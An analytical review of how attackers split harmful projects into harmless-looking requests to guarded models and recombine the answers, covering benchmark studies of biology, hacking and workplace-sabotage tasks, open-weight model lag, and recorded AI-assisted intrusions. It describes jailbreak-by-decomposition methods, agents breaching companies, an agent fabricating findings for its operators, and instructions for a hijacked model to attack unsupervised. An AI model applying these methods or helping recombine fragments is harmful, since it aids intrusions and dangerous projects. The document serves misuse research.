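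Claude 3 Haiku complied often enough to serve as planner and composer too. Its success rate rose from 3.8% alone to 10.8% when it solved its own related tasks, and to 13.1% when Opus solved them. But its refusal rate also fell, from 85% to 55% and then 52%. Among the attempts it did not refuse, it succeeded about a quarter of the time in all three conditions. The related examples made Haiku refuse to write the script less often, but there is no sign that they made it better at writing it.

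The last experiment tested tweets meant to lower a reader's opinion of a politician. GPT-4 simulated the readers, using past posts from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. Mistral 7B succeeded 47.3% of the time alone, 68.0% after working through related tasks of its own, and 71.7% when Opus solved those tasks instead. Opus contributed less than four points of the 24-point gain. When a tweet had to work on two readers at once, the rates were 17.7%, 25.3% and 33.7%, and Opus accounted for about half the gain. It makes sense that a stronger model would help more when a tweet has to work on two readers, but all these results are based on GPT-4's simulations rather than real people's reactions.

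The code-editing and hacking tasks differ too much for a direct comparison of human and automatic planning. One plausible reason for the gap is that the person's plan guaranteed that the guarded model would produce something close to the finished product, while the three related tasks Mixtral planned might not cover the part it couldn't do.

### Choosing an answer from a set of notes

Brown and colleagues' main test (2025, revised 2026) had 50 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, planned the sub-questions and chose the final answer. A guarded model answered the sub-questions, with a limit of 12 calls per question.

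Brown and colleagues kept only about 1% of the candidate questions. They kept a question if safety-trained models refused it, weak models usually got it wrong, and several strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer. They counted that answer as correct, so the test measures whether the attack reaches the answer strong models would give. The selection also favours questions where a strong model can add the most.

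| Guarded model | Asked directly | Split | Split, with a better planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

The rise from 1.3% to 45.3% for GPT-5 overstates the attack's power. The starting figure is low because a refusal counts as a wrong answer, whereas guessing among four options would score 25%. A fairer baseline is Qwen doing all three jobs itself, which scored about 28% to 33% depending on the number of sub-questions. Access to GPT-5 therefore added between 12 and 18 points.

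Every row of the "Split" column used the same planner and composer, so the differences must come from what the guarded models supplied. With help from o3-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the small composer chose the right answer about four times in five. It scored far lower with GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which answered fewer than half of the sub-questions. A 7-billion-parameter model was evidently good enough to combine the notes when it had them, and its main limitation was a lack of notes.

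Better planning also raised the score for six of the seven guarded models. The gain was largest for o3, at 16.8 points. For GPT-5 it was 5.3 points, or fewer than three questions out of 50. The composer stayed the same throughout, but the improved attack changed more than the planner, so better planning may not account for all of the gains.

This suggests that requesting the right pieces is a separate limit, and that a model can get better at it without learning more about the subject. When the improved planner worked with Qwen alone, without access to a guarded model, accuracy hardly changed. The planner had become better at getting useful information from a more knowledgeable model, but it hadn't learned any biology that would help it answer.

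Some apparent failures of integration may therefore be failures of planning. A composer can't use a fact that the sub-questions didn't cover. A skilled person would notice the gap and ask another question, but the planner in this test wrote all its sub-questions before it received any answers.

Multiple choice makes the planner's and composer's jobs easier than they would be in a real project. The planner is given the four possible answers and can generate a question about each, whereas someone building something has no such list. The composer may need only one good note to settle the question, and it never has to make two notes work together. Answering is also a single step, so errors can't compound and ruin the result as they do in long projects.

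Brown and colleagues also tested splitting on an established set of questions that the strong model was willing to answer. Splitting gave lower accuracy than asking directly, which matches the assumption in the earlier arithmetic, so an attacker has reason to split a question only when the model would otherwise refuse. The gain from splitting was smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions, which the models refused less often. In biology, it was also generally smaller when stronger open-weight models, which needed less help, did the planning and composing.

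### A workplace that holds the pieces together

DecompBench, a 2026 benchmark by Kothamasu and colleagues, comes closest to real work because its agents must change things in a simulated company. The researchers wrote 101 attack outlines by hand, each with a diagram of which steps depend on which, and expanded them into 253 tasks. Almost half concern audit tampering or financial crime. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, divided the tasks into 1,522 subtasks.

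Each task has about four checkpoints, and an attempt must pass them all to count as a full success. Fixed rules, rather than a model's judgment, decide three-quarters of the checkpoints, for example by testing whether a certain row now exists in a database. GPT-4o judged the rest, at least in part, and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 150.

| Agent | Whole task: full success | Split task: full success | Split task: refused a piece | Split task: capability failure |
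|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 68.3% | 5.7% | 26.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 68.1% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 64.4% | 9.1% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 2.8% | 53.0% | 5.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 48.2% | 16.6% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 42.7% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 15.7% | 32.0% | 1.8% | 66.1% |

The near-zero scores on whole tasks mostly reflect refusals, so they don't show what these agents could do if they didn't refuse. Kothamasu and colleagues also tested one fully compliant model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It attempted all 253 whole tasks, completed none and passed 5.9% of the checkpoints. The tasks are therefore too hard for a weak model when they aren't split up. The researchers didn't give that model the split versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether it could have followed someone else's plan.

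GPT-4o planned how the fragments would fit together before any work began, and the shared environment held them. No model collected the fragments and built something from them, so the 68% figure is not a success rate for recomposition by a model.

A plan must be workable to lead to full success, so at least two-thirds of GPT-4o's plans were workable. But GPT-4o had some advantages that an outsider might lack, including a description of the environment with the real names of its files, tables and users. Every task also came from a diagram in which the dependencies were already consistent.

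Kothamasu and colleagues' results on MT-AgentRisk, an older benchmark, suggest that splitting helps less when tasks weren't designed to be divisible. Splitting its 365 tasks raised GPT-5-mini's score from 32.6% to 48.5%, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 31.8% to 44.7% and Qwen3-Coder-30B's from 29.6% to 50.7%. These gains ranged from 13 to 21 points, while GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 68 points on DecompBench. The gains were smaller partly because the agents refused fewer of MT-AgentRisk's whole tasks and so started higher. But GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also scored about 20 points lower after the split than they did on DecompBench, and they refused more of the pieces.

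Two of the newest models did worse than smaller models from the same developers. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate on the split tasks was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. Extra refusals account for 11 of the 20 points and 8 of the 25, and capability failures account for the rest. The larger models ran only once, but the smaller two had standard deviations of less than two points over three runs, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

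Kothamasu and colleagues read the records and concluded that the larger models were overthinking, but this is their interpretation and they didn't measure it. Whatever the cause, the result concerns agents that carry out a plan written by an older model, one piece at a time and with no memory of earlier pieces. It doesn't show how well GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5 would plan a project or repair one that had gone wrong, because neither model was asked to do so.

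### Where the split tasks went wrong

Most of the split tasks that fell short did so because of capability failures. Kothamasu and colleagues sorted these failures into eight groups, and no group accounted for more than 30% of any agent's failures. For four of the agents, the largest group was incorrect use of a service, such as a malformed command. Such an error occurs within one fragment, and the service usually reports it immediately.

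Other failures occurred when results passed from one subtask to the next. In one task, each subtask had to obtain information that the next one needed. The agent misread a reply during one subtask and passed on the wrong value, which every later step relied on. It checked nothing between steps and reported success throughout. A person who understood the project might have seen that the value made no sense.

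In 57% of GPT-5-mini's 198 failed attempts, the first error was in the last third of the subtasks, compared with 28% in the first third and 15% in the middle. This may be because later steps depend on more of the earlier work, or the final steps may simply be harder. An attacker whose project fails near the end has most of the work done and needs somebody who can fix the last few steps.

The failures also clustered within tasks. GPT-5-mini passed 87.4% of all checkpoints. If each of a task's four checkpoints had that chance independently, it would have completed about 58% of the tasks, but it completed 68.3%. For Claude Opus 5, the same calculation gives about 15%, but it completed 42.7%. When a model fails a task, it therefore tends to miss several checkpoints, as one would expect where steps build on one another or a refusal removes a piece that other steps need. Fixing one early error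 could then allow the model to pass several more checkpoints.

Success showed no consistent trend with the number of subtasks, even though the formula predicts a decline. The longer and shorter plans belong to different tasks, so this isn't strong evidence against the formula. The plans also have only three to nine subtasks, which is too few to show how these agents would handle a long project.

### How far the results can be compared

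| Study and task | Planner | What did the integrating | Measure of success | Comparison | Split project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues: flawed programs, 300 cases | A person, once | Llama 2 70B edits one working program | GPT-4's judgement | 3.3%, same model doing both steps | 42.7% |
| Jones and colleagues: hacking scripts, 130 cases | Mixtral | Mixtral adapts three solved examples | GPT-4's judgement | 10.8%, same model alone | 21.5% |
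| Jones and colleagues: tweets for one simulated reader | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B adapts three solved examples | GPT-4 in the role of the reader | 68.0%, same model solving its own examples | 71.7% |
| Brown and colleagues: 50 biology questions, GPT-5 as the guarded model | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B picks one of four answers | Match with the answer strong models agreed on | About 28–33%, same model doing all three jobs | 45.3%, or 50.6% with a better planner |
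| Kothamasu and colleagues: 253 workplace tasks, seven agents | GPT-4o | The shared environment | Mostly fixed rules | At most 2.8% for six agents and 15.7% for the seventh, on whole tasks | 42.7–68.3% for the six and 32.0% for the seventh |

The percentages in the last column can't be compared directly, because a model that picks the right answer 45% of the time has done much less than an agent that completes 43% of a set of workplace tasks. The baselines also differ. Jones and colleagues compare a weak model combined with a stronger one against the same weak model alone, which isolates the stronger model's contribution. In DecompBench, the baseline is the agents' score on whole tasks, which is low mainly because the agents refused.

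All the tasks are artificial, and the researchers made sure that each was possible. Brown and colleagues discarded questions on which strong models disagreed, Kothamasu and colleagues checked every task by hand for coherence, and the programs and scripts in the 2024 study each had to fit in a single file. A real attacker doesn't know in advance whether the project can succeed, so after a failure they can't tell whether to try again or choose a different goal.

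None of the main results isolates integration skill, which would require giving the same fragments to different composers. The code-editing test comes nearest to this design, since every composer worked on programs from the same guarded model, but each received only one fragment. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) grades integration more directly. Judge models compare two finished answers to the same harmful request, partly on how well the fragments form a usable whole. But the experiment keeps the composer fixed and changes the guarded model that supplies the fragments, so it ranks the guarded models rather than the composers.

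The three studies also lack a human integrator. Brown and colleagues suggest that a weak, willing model can serve as a cheap but imperfect stand-in for a person without expertise. The comparison is rough, because Qwen2.5-7B was probably trained on more biology than most novices have read, but a novice can spend a week on a problem, try something out or ask a friend. None of the experiments includes a stand-in for a skilled person, so there is no way to tell how much one would have raised the success rates. The difference could vary a great deal between tasks. A competent programmer could probably make the required change to almost any working program, so Llama 2 70B's 43% would be far below what a skilled person could achieve. In the biology test, even an expert would have been short of material, because GPT-5 had declined more than half of the sub-questions.

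## Could a model good enough to recombine fragments do without them?

A composer needs some skill to use the fragments, but a skilled enough composer could do the whole project alone. Splitting helps an attacker only if the composer's skill falls between these two levels, and the gap between them depends on the project. Choosing an answer from a set of notes takes little skill, which is why a 7-billion-parameter model could do it in Brown and colleagues' main experiment. If joining the fragments is about as hard as writing them, a model that can join them can probably write them too.

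Uplift here is the composer's success rate with the strong model's help minus its success rate without it. Both rates rise as the composer improves, so uplift can go up or down.

### A toy example

Suppose a project has five fragments and five joins, and all ten must be right. The composer gets any step right with probability $a$, whatever happens at the others. If it works alone, it succeeds with probability $a^{10}$. If a guarded model writes the fragments and gets each one right 95% of the time, the composer only has to make the joins, and the project succeeds with probability $0.95^5 a^5$. The uplift is then

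$$a^5\,(0.95^5 - a^5).$$

| Composer right per step ($a$) | Success alone | Success with help | Uplift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 13.0% | 10.2 |
| 85% | 19.7% | 34.3% | 14.6 |
| 90% | 34.9% | 45.7% | 10.8 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 0 |

Fragments from the guarded model add little when the composer is too weak to join them or strong enough to write equally good ones itself. Uplift peaks in between, at about 15 points, when the composer gets about 83% of steps right. Above 95%, the composer's own fragments would be better, so the attacker would stop asking the guarded model for them.

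Success with help rises with each row of the table. When uplift reaches zero, the attacker succeeds 60% of the time, about twice as often as when uplift peaks. A low uplift figure is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous an attacker is unless the success rates are reported with it.

### Stronger composers on the biology questions

Brown and colleagues repeated their biology test with four open-weight models that were close to the frontier at the time. Each model split the questions and chose the final answers, while GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 answered six sub-questions per question.

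| Composer | Alone | With GPT-5 | Uplift | With Gemini 2.5 | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | 34% | 71% | 37 | 81% | 47 |
| Kimi K2 | about 50% | 76% | about 26 | 83% | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 78% | 10 | 88% | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 73% | 0 | 85% | 12 |

Uplift falls steadily as the unaided score rises, as in the lower half of the toy table. The differences in uplift come almost entirely from the starting points, since the four models' unaided scores span 39 points but their scores with Gemini's help are within 7 points of one another. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B reached 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main experiment, so a stronger composer added little once the notes were good.

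It added much more with GPT-5, where the small composer had scored only 45%. GPT-5 had declined more than half of the small model's sub-questions, and a composer that knows more biology can fill such gaps itself. Those refusals may also explain why Qwen3-235B gained zero points from GPT-5's help, with an uncertainty of 6 points either way. Gemini still raised Qwen3-235B's score by 12 points, which suggests that the model could benefit from help but got little or nothing from the answers GPT-5 gave.

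These results don't show the upper half of the toy table, where uplift rises with ability. Multiple choice requires so little skill from a composer that even the 7-billion-parameter model was already past that stage. The code-editing test by Jones and colleagues gives a hint of the rise. Llama 2 7B gained 10 points from Claude 3 Opus's programs and Llama 2 70B gained 39, although the smaller model's refusals explain part of the difference.

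Two features of the biology test distort the uplift figures. One is that refusals lowered some of the unaided scores. Brown and colleagues note that this happened with Kimi K2 and Llama. Llama scored 81% with Gemini's notes, so it must have answered at least that share of the questions, and part of its 47-point gain may come from refusing less often. An attacker doesn't need a guarded model for that part, since modest further training can remove an open-weight model's refusals. If Llama without refusals scored 68% alone, as Qwen2.5-72B did, its uplift would be 13 points.

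The answer key creates the other distortion, which mostly works in the opposite direction. Three strong models, DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1, had to agree on each answer. This requirement removed every question on which Qwen3 differed from the other two, where outside help might have corrected it. The key therefore probably raises Qwen3-235B's unaided score and lowers its uplift. The model still matched the key only 73% of the time, perhaps because a different version of Qwen3 helped to set the key or because its answers vary from run to run. If all three models shared a mistake, a composer that found the true answer would be marked wrong.

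These problems affect Qwen2.5-72B least of all the composers, and its uplift was 10 points with GPT-5 and 20 with Gemini. Brown and colleagues did little tuning for the stronger composers and didn't give them the improved planner, so a determined attacker might gain more. But Qwen2.5-72B already got two-thirds of the questions right without help.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Whether splitting stays worthwhile depends partly on the gap between the best guarded models and the best models an attacker can run without safeguards. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model matching it.

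Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. In May 2026 it found that the lag since January had averaged four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had estimated a lag of three months and 7 points.

The lag is often longer on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two leading open-weight models, four to seven months behind, compared with the six to ten months the institute had measured through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published the same month by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model from six months earlier overall, but with one from four months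 earlier on cyber tasks. The latest cyber figure is six to seven months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis that covers the newer GLM-5.3.

The most recent overall figure is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and found that the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

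| Date of estimate | Source | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Overall index | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Overall index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber, two models | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall and cyber | about 6 and 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Overall index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 months |

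These figures don't form a single trend, because the tests and the ways of dating the lag differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, and the figure grew to 93 only because another 29 days had passed. All the estimates compare released models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. That matters less here, because an attacker can't send sub-questions to an unreleased model.

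Which abilities lag also can't be seen from an average. CAISI found GLM-5.2 close to three leading closed models on advanced school mathematics and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where it scored 91.4% and they scored 90.9% to 95.5%. It was far behind on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a whole command-line tool in another programming language and the result is run through hidden tests. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7% of those tests, and the closed models passed 60.7% to 80.1%. On a benchmark of exploit development, it scored 21.4% and they scored 38.1% to 57.2%.

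AISI's results support the same conclusion. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because one step is too hard or because it can't keep a long plan going.

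Open-weight models therefore seem closest to the frontier in answering questions and furthest from it in building something with many parts. A guarded model's fragments are mostly answers to questions, so they would give an open-weight model the help it needs least. The open-weight model would still have to combine the fragments, which is the kind of work it does worst.

### If the lag closes

Splitting a project to get past refusals makes sense only if the guarded model can do something that an unguarded one can't. If open-weight models caught up completely with guarded ones, an attacker could give one of them the whole project and avoid the extra work of recombining answers. In some recorded attacks, the operators have already moved to models they run themselves.

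The best evidence for this future is the drop in AISI's cyber lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. A Mozilla report, which Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarised in September 2026, adds further support. Mozilla used data from METR, a research group that measures time horizons, to estimate a lag of 4.4 months. It calculated that the time horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in roughly a year. That is a long extrapolation from a fitted curve, and Mozilla campaigns for open models.

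Attackers may already be able to do some harmful work without fragments. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 (*Open-weight models*) that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. For a task like that, an attacker who can run GLM-5.3 has no obvious reason to collect fragments from a guarded model. GLM-5.3 also completed more of the split tasks in DecompBench than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so a guarded model isn't always better at the work.

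### If the lag persists

Other figures suggest that the gap changes size but doesn't disappear. Epoch AI's overall estimate of the gap rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. The releases Raschka lists were 71, 130, 95, 64 and 175 days behind when they came out, with no clear decline since 2024. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

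The gap could also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a possible lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones. It attributes this to tighter US rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and to American laboratories making it harder to train rival models on their own models' outputs. The estimate is a projection, and not all strong open-weight models come from China. Amazon released one in December.

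Even if the composer always lags behind the guarded model, the projects that splitting helps most become longer as both models improve. Suppose that in the toy example the composer now gets 98% of steps right and the guarded model 99%. The guarded model's help then raises success on the ten-step project only from 82% to 86%, but on a project with 50 fragments and 50 joins, it raises success from 13% to 22%.

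An attacker who can't assemble the fragments for a given project may only have to wait four to seven months, because if progress continues, an open-weight model will by then be able to do what the guarded one can do now. Splitting the project into fragments therefore gives the attacker a head start of a few months, which could still matter a great deal where defenders need that time to repair a weakness.

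However, long projects require more integration, and the results on PortBench and the simulated attack suggest that open-weight models lag most in this kind of work. A composer that can't yet integrate a long project belongs near the top of the toy table, where good fragments add little. A persistent lag therefore makes splitting useful only if the composer's ability to join pieces isn't too far behind the guarded model's ability to write them.

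### If models remain complementary

Combining two models can help even when neither is stronger overall. Suppose a project has ten steps, and each model has a 99% chance of getting each step right in one half of the project and a 90% chance in the other, but the two models are good at opposite halves. Either model alone completes the project 56% of the time. If each does the half it is better at, the success rate rises to 90%.

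Brown and colleagues describe several ways in which a guarded model could keep such an advantage. It may run much faster. In their example, an attacker's own copy of a model produces one token a second on an ordinary processor, while the developer's copy produces a hundred. The developer may also have connected its model to private data or useful tools. An attacker whose unguarded model has more knowledge might still benefit from a weaker guarded model that reasons more consistently over long tasks. These cases are hypothetical, and no experiment so far has measured how much uplift they would give.

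The hardware needed to run large models is the best evidence that speed could matter. According to Tom's Hardware, the files of Kimi K3 total about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 specialised processors. The best open model that fits on one such processor scored 23 points below the leading model on an overall index. An attacker who runs everything privately on modest equipment therefore faces a much longer lag than the published averages.

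Renting removes most of this disadvantage, because many companies sell access to open-weight models on their own servers. It can also be cheaper than using a closed model. AISI calculated that one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made the least progress.

There is less evidence of lasting differences in knowledge. The near-equal scores on science questions suggest that a guarded model can supply few general facts that a large open-weight model lacks. Specialised facts may be different. On the dangerous-biology questions, Gemini alone scored 65% and Qwen3-235B alone scored 73%, but Qwen3-235B reached 85% with Gemini's notes. Gemini's refusals had lowered its own score, so some of the gain may come from information it refused to give when asked directly.

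## How much skill do operators still supply in recorded attacks?

Agent software saves an attacker's instructions, the commands the agent ran and the results, so it often leaves a detailed record of what the attacker contributed. Investigators have recovered many of these logs since 2025. Unlike the experiments, the logs involve real attackers of differing skill who were trying to achieve a goal. All the cases below are attacks on computer systems, so they offer little guidance on other kinds of harmful project.

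### A state group that approved each stage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic says the Chinese state sponsors the group. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and banned the accounts.

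The group had built a framework in which Claude broke each attack into technical tasks for other copies of Claude, and each task looked legitimate by itself. The surrounding software tracked progress, moved the attack from one phase to the next and combined the results of many sessions. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones, and the group's own engineering went mainly into connecting them to Claude before any attack began.

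Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets. They also approved the move from finding weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take and keep. In one example, Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the review.

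These figures measure how much work people did, not how much the attack depended on them. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to validate every claimed result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Ten minutes of checking could therefore determine whether hours of automated work were useful. The 80–90% figure also excludes the work of building the framework.

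Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks on this scale. The case it reported isn't evidence of that, because the attackers were well resourced and professionally coordinated. The research firm Forrester was more cautious than Anthropic about how autonomous the AI was, writing in *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* that the attackers' use of AI "borders on being agentic".

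### An attacker who gave vague instructions

OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a very different case from early 2026, in which an attacker copied Claude Code and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, onto a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's whole working directory and gave it to OALABS, a security research group. The directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of breaches at 14 or more companies.

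Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes attacks in which Claude did nearly all the hacking. The attacker often typed a vague instruction of a few words and left the rest to the agent. Claude researched the target, looked for a weakness, wrote code to exploit it, checked that the access worked and collected the data. It also planned each intrusion and combined the steps. OALABS concluded that the attacker did not need to be an expert, because Claude provided most of the organisation and technical work he seemed unable to do himself.

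This is the clearest recorded example of a model supplying integration skill to someone who seems to lack it. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS describes as at least one generation behind the frontier. The two agents blocked only ten requests across all the sessions.

The attacker had less success making money from the breaches. Claude estimated what the stolen data might be worth, and after some refusals he obtained a list of ways to profit from it. Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything. He also revealed his identity by asking Claude to edit his CV.

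The attacker's vague instructions are weak evidence that he lacked skill, because experienced criminals write them too. *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) describes a ransomware gang called Aur0ra that gave terse commands to an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5. People may write short commands because they don't know what to ask for, or because they know the agent can work without more detail. The CV is better evidence of inexperience, but it shows poor judgement about security rather than an inability to hack. The attacker also regularly took over other people's agent installations, which takes some competence or a lot of help from an agent.

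We can't calculate a success rate from the 14 breaches without knowing how many companies the operator tried. The agent succeeded 70% of the time if he tried 20, but less than 1% of the time if he tried 2,000. In the second case, he needed only the patience to move on to another company when an attack failed.

### Operators who reached the limit of their own skill

Talos, the threat research group of the network company Cisco, reached a different conclusion from a wider set of logs in August 2026. Its analysis, *Keep going bro, you've got this*, covers about ten operators or groups, some of whom may have been doing legitimate security work. Talos found that operators' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Unskilled people could produce working malware but struggled to improve or repair it, while skilled people built far more capable systems.

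One of the novices, who understood little programming, had a model develop an entire tool for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. By the end, the novice appeared to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions. But they couldn't fix anything that broke without the model's help. For every repair, they had to get past the model's objections, which grew stronger as the purpose became clearer.

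Another operator kept asking a model for serious security flaws of every kind at once, without suggesting where to look, and complained when the results were poor. Talos thinks reports produced this way are probably of low value because the people who submit them can't answer questions about them. A third operator, whom Talos rates as a junior-to-intermediate security worker, had an agent try passwords on a website and asked for a bigger batch when none worked. The log records about 1.9 million attempts without a successful login.

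The most revealing case is a bulk-mail operation whose operator knew a great deal about sending mail at scale but had only novice-to-intermediate programming skills. The operator contributed several design ideas, then often told the AI only what result they wanted. The AI inspected the server, chose how to proceed, made the changes and tested them, so it did most of the integrating.

The resulting system had persistent faults. The signatures that prove where an e-mail came from failed throughout the period the logs cover. The delivery statistics contradicted each other, and one report listed all 2,050 messages sent as delivered. The operator recognised that the figures were implausible and told the AI to find out why. The AI then spent much of its time fixing problems its own earlier changes had caused.

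In the web shop example, this operator is like someone who could not have written the payment code but could tell that a day's takings looked wrong. The operator could judge the finished whole because they knew the business. The AI could often trace a fault after the operator pointed it out, but it was less reliable at noticing faults itself.

Another operator, whom Talos rates as an intermediate systems operator and a weaker programmer, used AI to turn public research on a software flaw into a system for stealing passwords and keys. Talos thinks this person's greatest strength is quickly integrating public techniques. The system still contained mislabelled flaws and features that didn't do what they claimed. Its target list had 9,180 machines, and the recovered files contain output from 54 of them. No conversations survive from this case, so it is unknown how much of the integration the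 person did and how much the AI did.

Talos's general conclusion fits these cases, but Talos judged skill largely from the same logs and software that showed how well each operator did. An analyst who finds a broken tool has a reason to rate its maker a novice, so some link between skill and success would appear even if skill made no difference. The operators also had different goals and used different models. The bulk-mail case is less open to the first objection because the evidence of the person's knowledge, such as their questions about suspicious figures, is separate from the quality of the code.

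### One person directing twelve agents

In November 2026 the security company Acronis described an operation it calls BOSSAI, which one person ran with a dozen AI agents. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that some agents wrote code, others scanned websites and others carried out attacks. The agents did not interact with one another, and the operator combined their work.

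The operator therefore still assigned the tasks and combined the results, though some of the work needed little attention. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) explains that the operator could assign tasks and follow several operations at once from ordinary messaging apps. Reusable instructions carried procedures from one campaign to the next, and agents could choose and run several of the tools without asking for approval.

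BOSSAI also combined guarded models with weaker ones that refused fewer requests, as Jones and colleagues did in 2024. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused requests to find or exploit weaknesses, so the operator ran other models on rented hardware for that part. A person did the combining, whereas in the 2024 experiment the weak model did it.

The agents targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including a patient-care system belonging to Taipei's fire department. In Thailand the agents found 489 targets across 45 universities and took data from three of the universities. They also collected about 206,800 residential phone records in Mexico.

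Acronis concludes that one person can now do what used to take a team, but it also says that this person built the kind of system that many professionals strive to build. Together, these claims mean that an attack needs fewer skilled people, but not that it needs none. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy who each sustained campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Those cases also leave open whether the remaining operator must be skilled. Replacing nine members of a ten-person team would be a great change, but the recomposition bottleneck would remain if the tenth still had to be an expert.

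The gain for skilled attackers can be modest. Researchers at the security company Gambit studied 28 chat sessions from the Aur0ra gang, whose members directed the attacks themselves. Gambit's head of threat intelligence told Satter that the agent probably made the gang 30% to 50% faster. Reuters reviewed part of the material and identified six of the victims, but could not establish how much the agent had contributed to the break-ins.

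### When nobody steps in during the attack

Several systems have run with no human decisions between the start and the result. Talos describes one, Hephaestus, that carried out a series of successful intrusions over several months, mainly in South-East Asia. It divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 playbooks, each covering one stage. No agent had the full objective. The people who wrote the playbooks had decided beforehand how the stages would connect, so the system still depended on human skill, as the fixed scripts in the early experiments did.

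Symantec captured an agent with a similar design in the summer of 2026, although nobody saw it succeed. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI model, and the attackers sent it their complete instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers instructed a hijacked model to find targets, break in and install software that mines cryptocurrency, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions came with about 74 tools, but the decoy did not run them, so the instructions show what the operators intended but not what the agent could do.

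The plan's 100,000 steps probably don't form a single chain, because an agent that fails against one machine can try another, and its earlier successes still count. If each step had to be right for the next to work, the earlier arithmetic would give reason to doubt the plan. Even with 99.9% reliability per step, the agent would have almost no chance of finishing.

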